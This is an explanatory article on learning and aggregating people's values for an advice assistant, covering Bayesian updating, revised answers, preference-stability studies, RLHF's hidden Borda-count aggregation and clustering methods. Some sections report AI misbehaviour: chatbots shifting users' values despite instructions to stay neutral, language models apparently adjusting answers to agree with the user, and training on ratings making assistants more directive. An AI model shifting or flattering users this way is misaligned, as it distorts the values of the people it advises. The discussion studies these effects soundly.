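Before calibration, the predictions still varied much less than human answers. The study also compares value personas only with other prompts, so it doesn't show whether a regression on the same ten answers would do as well. Some test questions, such as how important religion is, are close to what the personas already describe. The method predicts populations, and Abels and colleagues stress that this doesn't make it accurate for individuals. The method is a reasonable way to extend a survey to new questions, but the designer needs real people's answers to build the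 personas.

### Asking, or staying neutral

If the designer has no human sample and no trustworthy prior, the assistant can use several priors and act only when they all lead to the same advice. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) similarly uses a set of priors, and its range of estimates widens when the data conflict with the designers' assumptions.

Suppose the parent-care assistant considers every prior from 5% to 50% for the duty camp. After one "duty" answer, the range is 17% to 80%, which is wider than before. After three, it is 77% to 98%, so the low end is still below the assistant's 80% threshold. After four, it is 93% to 99.6%, and the assistant can recommend that the daughter stay. With the correct prior, two answers would have been enough. Considering the whole range therefore means asking users in the duty camp at least two more questions,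 and many will stop answering before then.

The assistant needs a default for users whose values it hasn't managed to learn. It could set out what the daughter and her father would each gain and lose under each plan, and leave the choice to the user. This is less helpful than a good recommendation but much less harmful than a wrong one. Recommending whatever most people prefer would not be neutral, because it would apply the population prior without knowing whether it fits these users.

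## When people revise their answers

Suppose a user of the parent-care assistant first says that the daughter should take the job abroad, and later changes her answer to "turn it down". The first answer lowered the probability that the user belongs to the duty camp from 0.40 to 0.14. The new probability should depend on why the user changed her answer.

The assistant usually shouldn't count both answers as independent evidence, because she now stands by only one of them. Counting both would cancel them out and return the probability to 0.40, as if she had said nothing. The table shows better responses to four common reasons for changing an answer.

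| Reason for the change | What the assistant should do | Probability of the duty camp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She clicked the wrong button | Replace the old answer | 0.73 |
| She misread the question | Drop both answers, reword the question and ask again | 0.40 until she answers |
| She thought it over | Replace the old answer and give the new one more weight | 0.86 |
| Her values have changed since then | Keep both answers but let the old one fade | 0.65 if the old answer is two years old |

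If a user changes an answer because of a slip, the first answer isn't evidence of her values, so the assistant should count only the new one. If she misread the question, for example by taking "daily help" to mean shopping rather than washing and feeding, the wording may be at fault, and she may have misread it again when giving her second answer. If several users report the same problem, the designer should also trust earlier answers to that question less.

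A considered answer already takes the first one into account. If considered answers match a person's camp 90% of the time, the odds of duty against choice become 2/3 × 0.9/0.1 = 6, a probability of 0.86 for duty. The designer can check the 90% figure by comparing users' revised answers with their later answers to other questions. These should agree 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) if the figure is right, and 68% of the time if revised answers are no more reliable than any others.

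### When old answers should fade

If a user's values have really changed, both of her answers may have been accurate when she gave them. One way to handle this is to raise each answer's likelihood ratio to the power

*w* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the answer's age and *h* is a half-life that the designer chooses. With a half-life of one year, a two-year-old answer has a weight of 0.25. The old "choice" answer then divides the odds by 4^0.25 ≈ 1.41 instead of 4, and after the new "duty" answer the probability is 0.65.

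A half-life of one year is probably too short for values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites evidence that people's broad priorities usually change slowly, over years. A short half-life also harms people with minority views, because estimates of their values move back towards the population prior. For a user who gave two "duty" answers, the estimate starts at 0.91 but falls to 0.57 after two years without new answers, and the assistant would no longer recommend that the daughter stay. The assistant should ask the user again instead of acting on the lower estimate.

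Fading treats every old answer as slightly doubtful, whether or not anything has changed. A designer can instead include the possibility of change in the model. Suppose a user answers "choice" twice, then "duty" twice a year later. If people never change camps, the order doesn't matter and the probability that she is in the duty camp is 0.40. Now suppose that 3% of all users move from choice to duty during the year and nobody moves the other way. Her answers are 16 times as probable if she moved as they are if she stayed in either camp. The probability that she moved therefore rises from 3% to 33%, and the probability that she is now in the duty camp is 0.61. If her answers had alternated, a change of values would explain them much less well.

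The assistant usually can't tell which of the four reasons applies, but it can ask, which takes the user one extra click. If she doesn't give a reason, replacing the old answer is the best default, because it respects what she says now without assuming that she thought harder about the new answer.

### Undoing an answer

To undo an answer, the system should remove it from a stored list and recalculate the posterior from the prior and the remaining answers. In the two-camp example, it could also divide the answer's effect out of the odds. But division doesn't work for methods such as BED-LLM, because it doesn't bring back possibilities that the answer ruled out.

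The system therefore needs to store, with every answer, the exact wording of the question, the options and their order, the date, and the reliability it assumed. It also needs to record everything it inferred from the answer. Suppose a user says she won't accept a care home more than an hour from her house, and later withdraws this. The system has to delete the rule, put the distant care homes back on the list, and remove any sentence in her profile that depended on it.

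Prompt-based assistants need particular care when a user withdraws an answer, because their earlier replies may repeat it. Deleting the user's original message isn't enough if the transcript still contains a reply such as "Since you want your father close by".

A withdrawn answer can also invalidate advice the assistant has already given. If the daughter withdraws one of two "duty" answers, the probability that she belongs to the duty camp falls from 0.91 to 0.73, which is too low for the assistant to recommend that she stay. The assistant should tell her that its recommendation no longer holds and ask another question. Her other answers remain valid evidence, even if the assistant chose those questions because of the answer she withdrew.

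If the designer has also used the answer to fit a population prior, removing it from one person's record doesn't remove its effect on the prior. For a simple model, the designer can refit the prior from the stored answers at regular intervals. Refitting a large trained model takes much more computation.

### How often people change moral answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two invented patients should get a kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 choices each in two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats.

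In the second of the paper's two studies, which had 52 participants after exclusions, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on three easy choices and 12% to 14% of the time on three choices that divided the participants. (The abstract gives 10% to 18% for controversial choices across both studies.) Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each of the six choices.

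These rates count how often a person departed from their usual answer, so two answers by the same person differ more often than that. On the least stable of the three choices, the reported average and spread imply that two answers differed roughly 20% of the time. This is close to the result in the study by Abdel Haq and colleagues, where 26% of choices between life stories changed after four weeks.

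Slips probably explain few of these changes. After each choice in the second study, a window showed which patient was about to get the kidney and let participants go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on controversial choices. Some people click through such windows without reading them, but a confirmation step clearly doesn't catch most answers that people later change.

A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), described patients by eight features and ran for up to five sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the average rate of changed answers ranged from 6% to 20% and was higher for choices that involved more trade-offs. But 1,410 people had started the study, and those who dropped out may well have been less consistent than those who stayed.

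Boerstler and colleagues point out that the close calls an assistant learns most from are also the questions whose answers people are most likely to change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) therefore recommends that designers consider how much people's answers vary before favoring close calls.

Both studies are about kidneys, and the participants were laypeople with nothing at stake. A daughter deciding about her father may be more consistent because she has thought about it for months, or less so because her feelings change with every visit.

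### Constructed preferences or noise

The psychologist Paul Slovic is closely associated with the view that people often have no ready-made preference and partly construct one when someone asks. On this view, a user's first answer about the daughter's job may be provisional. The opposing view is that people have stable priorities but report them with random errors, so a changed answer mostly reflects those errors.

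The noise view explains much of the kidney data. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights from all their choices and found that answers were less stable when the two patients scored about equally (the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability). People with fixed weights and some random error would show this pattern. So would people who pick either patient when they are indifferent, without any change in their priorities.

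The errors don't look careless, though. On the three controversial choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one of these choices, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

The follow-up contains better evidence for construction. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. People whose answers to the repeated choices were relatively stable relied on fewer features over time. Random error alone wouldn't produce such a steady trend.

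Tiredness could also explain why people change their answers. Someone who wants to finish quickly might look only at the years of life a patient would gain. Keswani and colleagues discuss both explanations. The assistant should give later answers more weight if people were working out what they think, but rely on the earlier ones if they were tired.

About 150 participants gave unstable answers, and the feature weights in the models fitted to those answers changed considerably between sessions. This doesn't prove that the participants' values changed. Each model was fitted to only 60 answers, so noise in the answers would shift the weights even if a person's priorities stayed the same.

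The evidence from predictions is more informative. For three of the four training sessions tested, a model trained on these participants' answers from one session became less accurate as more questions passed. Constant noise would have made predictions equally poor throughout, so either the participants' priorities were shifting or they were answering less carefully as the study went on.

A designer who thinks revised answers are noise can combine all the answers using a method that tolerates errors, while one who thinks people construct their preferences as they answer can give recent answers more weight. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show which method suits which person, so designers also need to collect people's reasons. An assistant could ask for a reason only when an answer conflicts with an earlier one, which would add little work for most users.

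The assistant can also repeat an important question after a break. If the user gives her original answer again, the change in between was probably noise. If she gives the new answer and can explain it, the assistant has good reason to use the higher weight in the table.

### Tools that invite revision

Some systems show users the inconsistencies in their answers. One is *Interactive Explainable Ranking*, by Chao Zhang and Abe Davis of Cornell University, which won a best paper award at the CHI conference in 2026. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the user first says how much each criterion matters, then picks the better option in a series of pairs. The tool flags choices that conflict with the stated priorities. If a car buyer says that price matters most but keeps picking red cars, it suggests changing the priorities or adding colour as a criterion.

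*Interactive Explainable Ranking* (CHI 2026) describes a tool that lets users create a mismatch between a ranking and its explanation, then examine it. The paper presents this as a departure from earlier ranking tools, which kept the two consistent at all times. The evidence is thin, since each of the two pilots had four people. In one, teaching assistants ranked ten student projects, and their rankings were close to the final course grades and to each other. The tool also needs users to put their criteria into words, which may be hard for someone who feels that a care home is wrong but can't say why.

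Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, compare people's choices with their written reasons. Their data come from a Dutch consultation on energy policy, in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six options and 876 explained at least one of their choices. If someone supports an option that usually appeals to people who value sustainability, but writes only about saving money, the system detects a conflict and prioritizes the value in the written reason.

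The system may also have misread the reason a person gave for her choice, so Liscio and colleagues propose asking her. She could correct the system's interpretation, or confirm it and then change her choice or explain further. Estimates that took conflicts between choices and reasons into account were closer to human evaluators' judgments. But the researchers simulated the follow-up by looking up the correct interpretation in labelled data, so the study doesn't show how people respond when a system points out a conflict. Their method for deciding whom to ask first did about as well as standard methods.

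The two tools handle conflicts in opposite ways. In the car example, both suggestions change the stated priorities to match the choices, while Liscio and colleagues give more weight to the reasons people state. They base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. That argument is weaker for people who choose by intuition and find reasons afterwards. If a user says that quality of care comes first but keeps picking the cheapest care home, she may have overstated her concern for quality, or she may be short of money and embarrassed to say so. The assistant should ask about the conflict without assuming that either the choices or the reasons are correct.

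*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people revise the assumptions behind an answer. The system breaks an open question into a series of decisions, each with several options that lead to different answers. If the question is whether we should fear death, one decision is whether death is annihilation or a transition to something else. The user can go back, pick the other option and see what follows. If a question about parent care were broken down the same way, the first decision might be whether the father's wishes outweigh his safety.

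Fifteen people tried the system on philosophy, poetry or rules for how an AI assistant should behave. The philosophy group developed an essay with ChatGPT and revised it after using the system. The group working on AI behaviour wrote a specification and then wrote it again. Participants said they could see the decisions behind the answers and understand how the alternatives were related. But everyone used the new system second, so some revisions may have come from having more time to think. The study also doesn't show that the revised versions were closer to what people would still believe a month later.

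### When the system influences the answer

An assistant can also cause a revision without recommending anything. Rahman and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 200 US adults. Participants read a real dilemma, advised the person who wrote it, and then rated how similar they felt to people in short descriptions, a standard way to measure values. They did this three times with different dilemmas, including one about a 23-year-old who wants to move out but provides most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability.

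Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were instructed to act as thinking partners and not to promote any values or recommend anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the summary readers, those who talked with a model shifted towards personal interests over social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

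The shift came mainly from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power, while participants' concern for others hardly fell. The conversations took longer than reading the summary, so the extra time on the dilemma may explain some of the effect. Participants' opinions of the model didn't predict how far they shifted, so asking users whether they trust the assistant won't reveal its influence.

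An assistant that asks a user what matters to her right after discussing care plans with her could therefore record a temporary shift as her lasting view. It should ask its main value questions before the discussion and repeat later any that it had to ask afterwards. A system that scores free-text answers for values would also partly be scoring its own words. In the same experiment, people's advice shared more words with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

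#### Users who ask the assistant to decide

An assistant probably influences users more when they want it to supply the answer. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies how often people ask a language model to make a personal judgment or decision for them, rather than to help them reach their own. For example, someone might ask "What should I do about Dad?" instead of "What are my options?"

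One study analysed about 141,000 messages from 52 people's AI chat histories, sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of personal questions that asked the AI to make the judgment rose over time. Only 12 of the 52 people correctly identified their most frequent kind of request, and after seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. The sample covers only Americans who already used AI regularly for personal matters, and most of those eligible didn't complete the study.

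In an experiment with 520 people, 20.0% of messages handed over a judgment when participants knew they were talking to an AI, compared with 11.1% when they thought they were talking to a person. (The "person" was also a language model, instructed to write like one, so its style may account for some of the difference.)

The chatbot's behaviour also affects how often people ask it to decide for them. Over three weeks, people made such requests in 5.4% of messages when their chatbot always affirmed them, 5.5% when it challenged them, and 4.4% when it was balanced. These figures measure requests, not changed values, but a user who asks the assistant to decide is presumably also more likely to accept its guess about her values.

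Cheng and colleagues made models less directive, either by adding to the prompt that the user wants to work the matter out herself or by training the models further. But users may not prefer this. In a test with 200 people, participants usually preferred the more directive reply, but when asked which reply would better help them form their own interpretation, they usually chose the less directive one. A developer who trains an assistant on immediate ratings may therefore make it more directive.

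#### Agreement with a displayed guess

An editable profile lets users correct mistakes, but it also shows them what the system expects, which could influence their answers. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier kidney experiment in which people's choices varied with the kind of feedback they received and its source. Direct evidence on displayed value profiles is lacking, but the running example shows how an assistant should allow for this risk.

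After one "choice" answer, the assistant displays "You seem to put individual choice first. Is that right?" Suppose 30% of users agree with whatever it displays, and the rest answer with the usual reliability of 0.8. Members of the choice camp then agree 86% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) and members of the duty camp 44% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). A "yes" therefore divides the odds that the user is in the duty camp by about 2, so the probability should fall from 0.14 to 0.08. An assistant that ignores the pressure to agree would divide the odds by 4 and lower the probability to 0.04.

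A "no" still multiplies the odds by 4, because only people who answer for themselves say no. An assistant should therefore give more weight to a correction than to a confirmation. It should also not count a confirmed profile as a new answer each time the user sees it without objecting.

A designer can measure how much the assistant's guess sways users by showing it to a random half of them and asking the other half a neutral question. In this example, 80% of the first group would give the "choice" answer, compared with 71% of the second. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 400 users in each group, so an assistant with fewer users may have to ask first and show its guess afterwards.

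## Estimating the values of a population from sparse answers

A developer who sets the assistant's default behaviour needs to know what share of users is in each camp, not which camp any one user is in. One answer per person is enough for this if the developer corrects for careless answers. In the running example, if a share *s* of answers are "duty", the estimated share of people in the duty camp is (*s* − 0.2)/0.6. With 1,000 people, an estimate of 40% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

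The correction requires the error rate, which the developer can estimate by asking each person two questions. If each answer matches the person's camp with probability *r*, a person's two answers agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)². The 68% agreement in the running example gives *r* = 0.8.

After two answers each, averaging everyone's posterior probability of being in the duty camp gives exactly the true share, 40%, provided that the prior is right. Assigning each person to their more likely camp and counting gives 28%, because only people with two "duty" answers are put in the duty camp.

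With answers from many people, the developer can also correct a wrong prior by repeatedly replacing it with the average posterior. Under the skewed 5% prior, the average posterior is 15%. Using 15% as the new prior raises the average to 26%, the next round raises it to 33%, and further rounds bring it closer to 40%. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights of their personas this way.

### Partial pooling

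Suppose a ministry wants to know the share of "duty" answers in each of 20 regions, but has only a few respondents in some of them. Separate estimates would be very noisy, and a single national figure would ignore real differences. Partial pooling borrows strength from the other regions by moving each region's figure towards the national average:

estimate = national average + *k* × (region's figure − national average),

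*k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*).

Here *τ* is the standard deviation of the true regional shares, *σ*² is the variance of a single answer and *n* is the number of respondents in the region. The same hierarchical model can supply a new user's prior, but here it is applied to groups. The table assumes a national average of 44%, a *τ* of 10 percentage points and a region where 80% of respondents say "duty".

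| Respondents in the region | *k* | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.29 | 54% |
| 50 | 0.67 | 68% |
| 200 | 0.89 | 76% |

With ten respondents per region, the typical error is 16 points for separate estimates, 10 for the national average and 8 for partial pooling. But partial pooling is much less accurate for an unusual region with few respondents. If 80% of the people there would say "duty", the ministry will plan for 54%.

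The pooled estimates also vary too little between regions. With ten respondents per region, their standard deviation is about 5 points, while the true figure is 10 and that of the separate estimates is 19. A ministry that wants to know how much regions differ should therefore report the model's estimate of *τ*, not the spread of the pooled estimates.

### Reweighting to known group sizes

Partial pooling doesn't help if the sample contains the wrong mix of people. Suppose the developer asks whether an ageing parent should have the final say about where he lives. Of the adult children, 30% say yes, and of the parents, 80% do. Adult children make up 80% of the sample because they are the ones who use the assistant, so total support is

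0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%.

Suppose each family the assistant advises includes one adult child and one parent. The population then divides evenly, and support is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%.

Reweighting makes this correction by counting each adult child as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 people and each parent as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The corrected estimate is somewhat less precise because it depends heavily on a few parents. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 for an evenly divided sample.

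Adjusting for several characteristics at once produces tiny groups. Five age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and 20 regions make 800 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 has an average of 1.25 respondents in each. Survey researchers handle this with multilevel regression and poststratification, in which they estimate support in every combination with partial pooling, then weight each estimate by the combination's size in the census.

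Reweighting corrects the sizes of groups, but not differences between the people who answered and the rest of their group. Suppose 10% of users of the career-advice app that produced the 5% prior are religious, and that 14% of religious users and 4% of secular users put duty first. Reweighting to a population that is half religious raises the estimate from 5% to only 9%, even though the true share is 40%. The app attracts ambitious people whatever their religion, so the developer needs respondents from somewhere else.

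### What pooled comparisons hide

Developers usually train a language model on many people's comparisons of its replies by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices and then steering the language model towards replies with high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study data that leave out something that affected the choices, which they call hidden context. An important example is who made each choice. They prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a freely adjustable score for each option.

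Suppose the parent-care assistant has three possible replies. Reply A leaves the decision to the father, B sets out both sides, and C urges the daughter to stay. Of the population, 55% rank them A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Adding up the share of people who prefer each reply to each of the other two gives

A: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10

B: 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45

C: 0.45 + 0 = 0.45.

B wins, although most people prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model even gets that majority wrong.

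| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions for each reply still add up to its actual total. For A, for example, 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10. Fitting the model forces these totals to match, so the scores follow the Borda count.

The pooled data also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two options, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the other option is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations choose each option half the time, so no method can determine from these choices which option is better on average.

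The lost information can matter a great deal to a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the students using it have high incomes and would rather read something else, training will make the assistant mention the grant less. But if mentioning it lowers each high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 20, it would raise average utility by 3.2 units per student.

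#### Should B win?

B is a reasonable default reply. Nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. Choosing B instead of A gives the majority a reply one place lower in their ranking and the minority a reply two places higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. They also give the usual objection that such a rule can select bland answers over distinctive ones.

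Choosing A can be defended because it beats both other replies head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failing to choose such an option as a known weakness of Borda count. B's victory also depends on including C, which everyone considers worse than B. Without C, A would win 55 to 45.

Adding a near-duplicate answer can also change the winner. Suppose the developer adds a rewording of A that everyone likes slightly less than A. A now scores 2.10 and B 1.90, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce many versions of the same answer, so the number of versions in the data may reflect how the developer sampled replies.

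*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the learned scores also depend on which pairs people compare. In this example, A wins if people compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as they compare either of the other pairs. The result can be even worse when each score must be a weighted sum of an option's features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that standard fitting methods can then rank an option above one that everyone prefers to it.

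People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If about two thirds of the majority falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.10 and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to lie. Its main example picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, which here would select A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time.

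Halpern and colleagues say that many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and treat the disagreement as noise. This seemingly technical step can determine the result without anyone noticing. The fitted scores then rank options by how many majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts A first. Majority rules have their own problem, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of people rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

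#### How much average utility pooling can lose

Another way to judge a rule is by how well off it leaves people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that RLHF builds a reward model for a "mythical user" whose utilities best explain everyone's choices. They measure the loss in average utility by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the population where that ratio is highest.

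They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 and noise parameter *β*. If each person answers one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)).

If people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 with probability 0.8, *β* is 1.39 and the bound is 1.16, a loss of about 13% of the best average utility. If the probability is 0.993, *β* is 5 and the bound is 2.5, a loss of about 60%. The worst case gets worse as answers become more reliable because the noise in answers shows how strong preferences are. People with a weak preference often pick the option they like less, but if everyone answers almost perfectly, weak and strong preferences produce nearly the same answers.

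For large *β*, the worst case for Borda count is at least about twice this bound. A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the bound. It chooses an option, or a random mixture of options, that no alternative beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. In the example with three replies, it would choose A. These results cover only worst cases, so they don't show which rule would serve the users of a parent-care assistant better.

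### One average, a distribution or a few clusters

A developer can avoid some of these problems by estimating more than one score per option. The table shows what each kind of output would reveal about the three replies.

| Output | What it shows | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One average score per reply | B comes first | 45% of people rank A last |
| A distribution of scores per reply | People disagree about A much more than about B | Whether the people who dislike A are the ones who like C |
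| A few clusters | 55% put A first and 45% put B first | People who fit neither cluster, and doubt about who belongs where |

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose the second option. Their model estimates a distribution of scores for each reply, described for example by a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. They calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies. The rest comes from hidden context.

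They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies, some labelled by which reply was more helpful and some by which was less harmful. With only one kind of label, *r*² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When they combined the labels without giving the model each label's type, *r*² fell to 0.53. So the method detected a conflict that nobody had marked in the data. But the conflict was between two sets of instructions, and GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels. Disagreement between people about family duty may be harder to detect.

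The distribution also allows more cautious training. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, the ordinary model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A version that took each reply's score from near the bottom of its distribution did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. On contested values, the cautious version would favour replies that no group strongly dislikes, so it would probably choose B again.

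#### Clusters of train travellers

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) takes the third approach. It uses data from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. Its model learns how well each route serves time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort, and assumes that all travellers agree on how well it does so. It then alternates between assigning each traveller to the cluster that best fits their choices and refitting the weights of the three values in each cluster.

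One set of weights for everyone matched 80.7% of choices, and three clusters matched 84.5%.

| Cluster | Average number of travellers | Main weights | Choices matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The clusters make sense, since business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster but 9% of the sample, and the model hadn't used trip purpose to form the clusters. However, the gain of 3.8 points is only about a third of a choice per traveller. The figures also seem to describe the same choices the model was fitted to, and adding clusters improves that kind of fit even when the groups aren't real.

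The comfort label is also somewhat loose. If one route had fewer changes but longer gaps between trains, the model could treat either as the more comfortable. This applied to 28% of cases, so "comfort" may partly reflect other things people liked.

#### Clusters in simulated societies

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) extends this method to tasks that take many steps. Its program compares whole courses of action, groups people by their weights and learns how to act for each group. During learning, people answer questions about new courses of action that the program has tried.

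The experiments used only simulated people. In one task, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The table shows the share of held-out comparisons that each person's assigned cluster predicted correctly.

| | Firefighters | Car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
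| True sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters found by the new method | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Rival that doesn't learn clusters | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Earlier clustering method | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method found close to the true number of groups among the firefighters but merged many groups in the car task, where it led the rival by less than two points. Part of its lead over the earlier clustering method may come from the additional questions, which the earlier method didn't use.

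Each simulated person supplied 100 comparisons about their overall priorities and another 100 about each value before the additional questions began, so these answers are not sparse either. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say that real applications will need fewer questions.

Both clustering methods assume that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This assumption is doubtful for family duty. One daughter may think duty means living with her father, while another thinks it means paying for the best care home she can afford. A model that gives "duty" a single meaning would probably estimate that one of them gives it less weight.

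### Eliciting a rule for settling conflicts

Once a developer knows how people differ, it still needs a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, also presented at AAMAS 2026, try to learn such a rule from a few questions. If an outcome causes harm *s*ⱼ to group *j*, which has weight *w*ⱼ, they define the total harm as

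*M*ₚ = (Σ *w*ⱼ *s*ⱼ^*p*)^(1/*p*).

The number *p* describes a person's idea of fairness. At *p* = 1, only the average harm counts, as in utilitarianism. As *p* grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and in the limit only that group counts.

Suppose one plan for a father's care harms him and his daughter by 4 each, and another harms one of them by 1 and the other by 6. With equal weights, the first plan has a total of 4 for any *p*. The second has a total of 3.5 if *p* is 1 and 4.3 if *p* is 2, and its total approaches 6 as *p* grows. Someone who picks the first plan therefore has a *p* above about 1.6. The next question can split the remaining range, as in a binary search, so halving the permitted error takes about one more question.

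Becquey and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and two Llama models, not on people. With an error limit of 0.0001, the search took at most ten questions on average and never more than 25. But the results depended on where the search began. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models appeared close to utilitarian when the search began at *p* = 1, and tended to favour the worst-off more when it began at the other extreme. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models may have adjusted their answers to agree with the user.

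The error limit therefore shows how narrow the final range is, not whether that range contains the model's real view, if it has one. The method also assumes that every answer follows from a single *p*, so one mistake can rule out the true value. People who answer correctly 80% of the time would get ten answers in a row right only 11% of the time.

### Whose answers count

The 55% support for letting the parent decide depends on counting adult children and parents equally. Support is 30% among adult children, who use the assistant, and 80% among parents, whose lives the decision is about. Siblings and paid carers are affected as well. A larger sample would make these figures more precise, but the developer would still have to decide which population to serve.

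The rankings of the three replies don't determine a winner either. A developer who wants a compromise will choose B, and one who puts the majority first will choose A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving each group influence in proportion to its size, which could mean using A for 55% of conversations and B for the rest. Asking people which rule they prefer doesn't solve this, because they may disagree about that too, and the developer would then need a rule for combining their answers.

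Giving each user the reply that suits her removes some of these conflicts, but not the one between a daughter and her father, who have to live with the same plan. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each of them. A developer that leaves this decision to a training method has still chosen a rule, so it should openly state that rule and whose answers it used.
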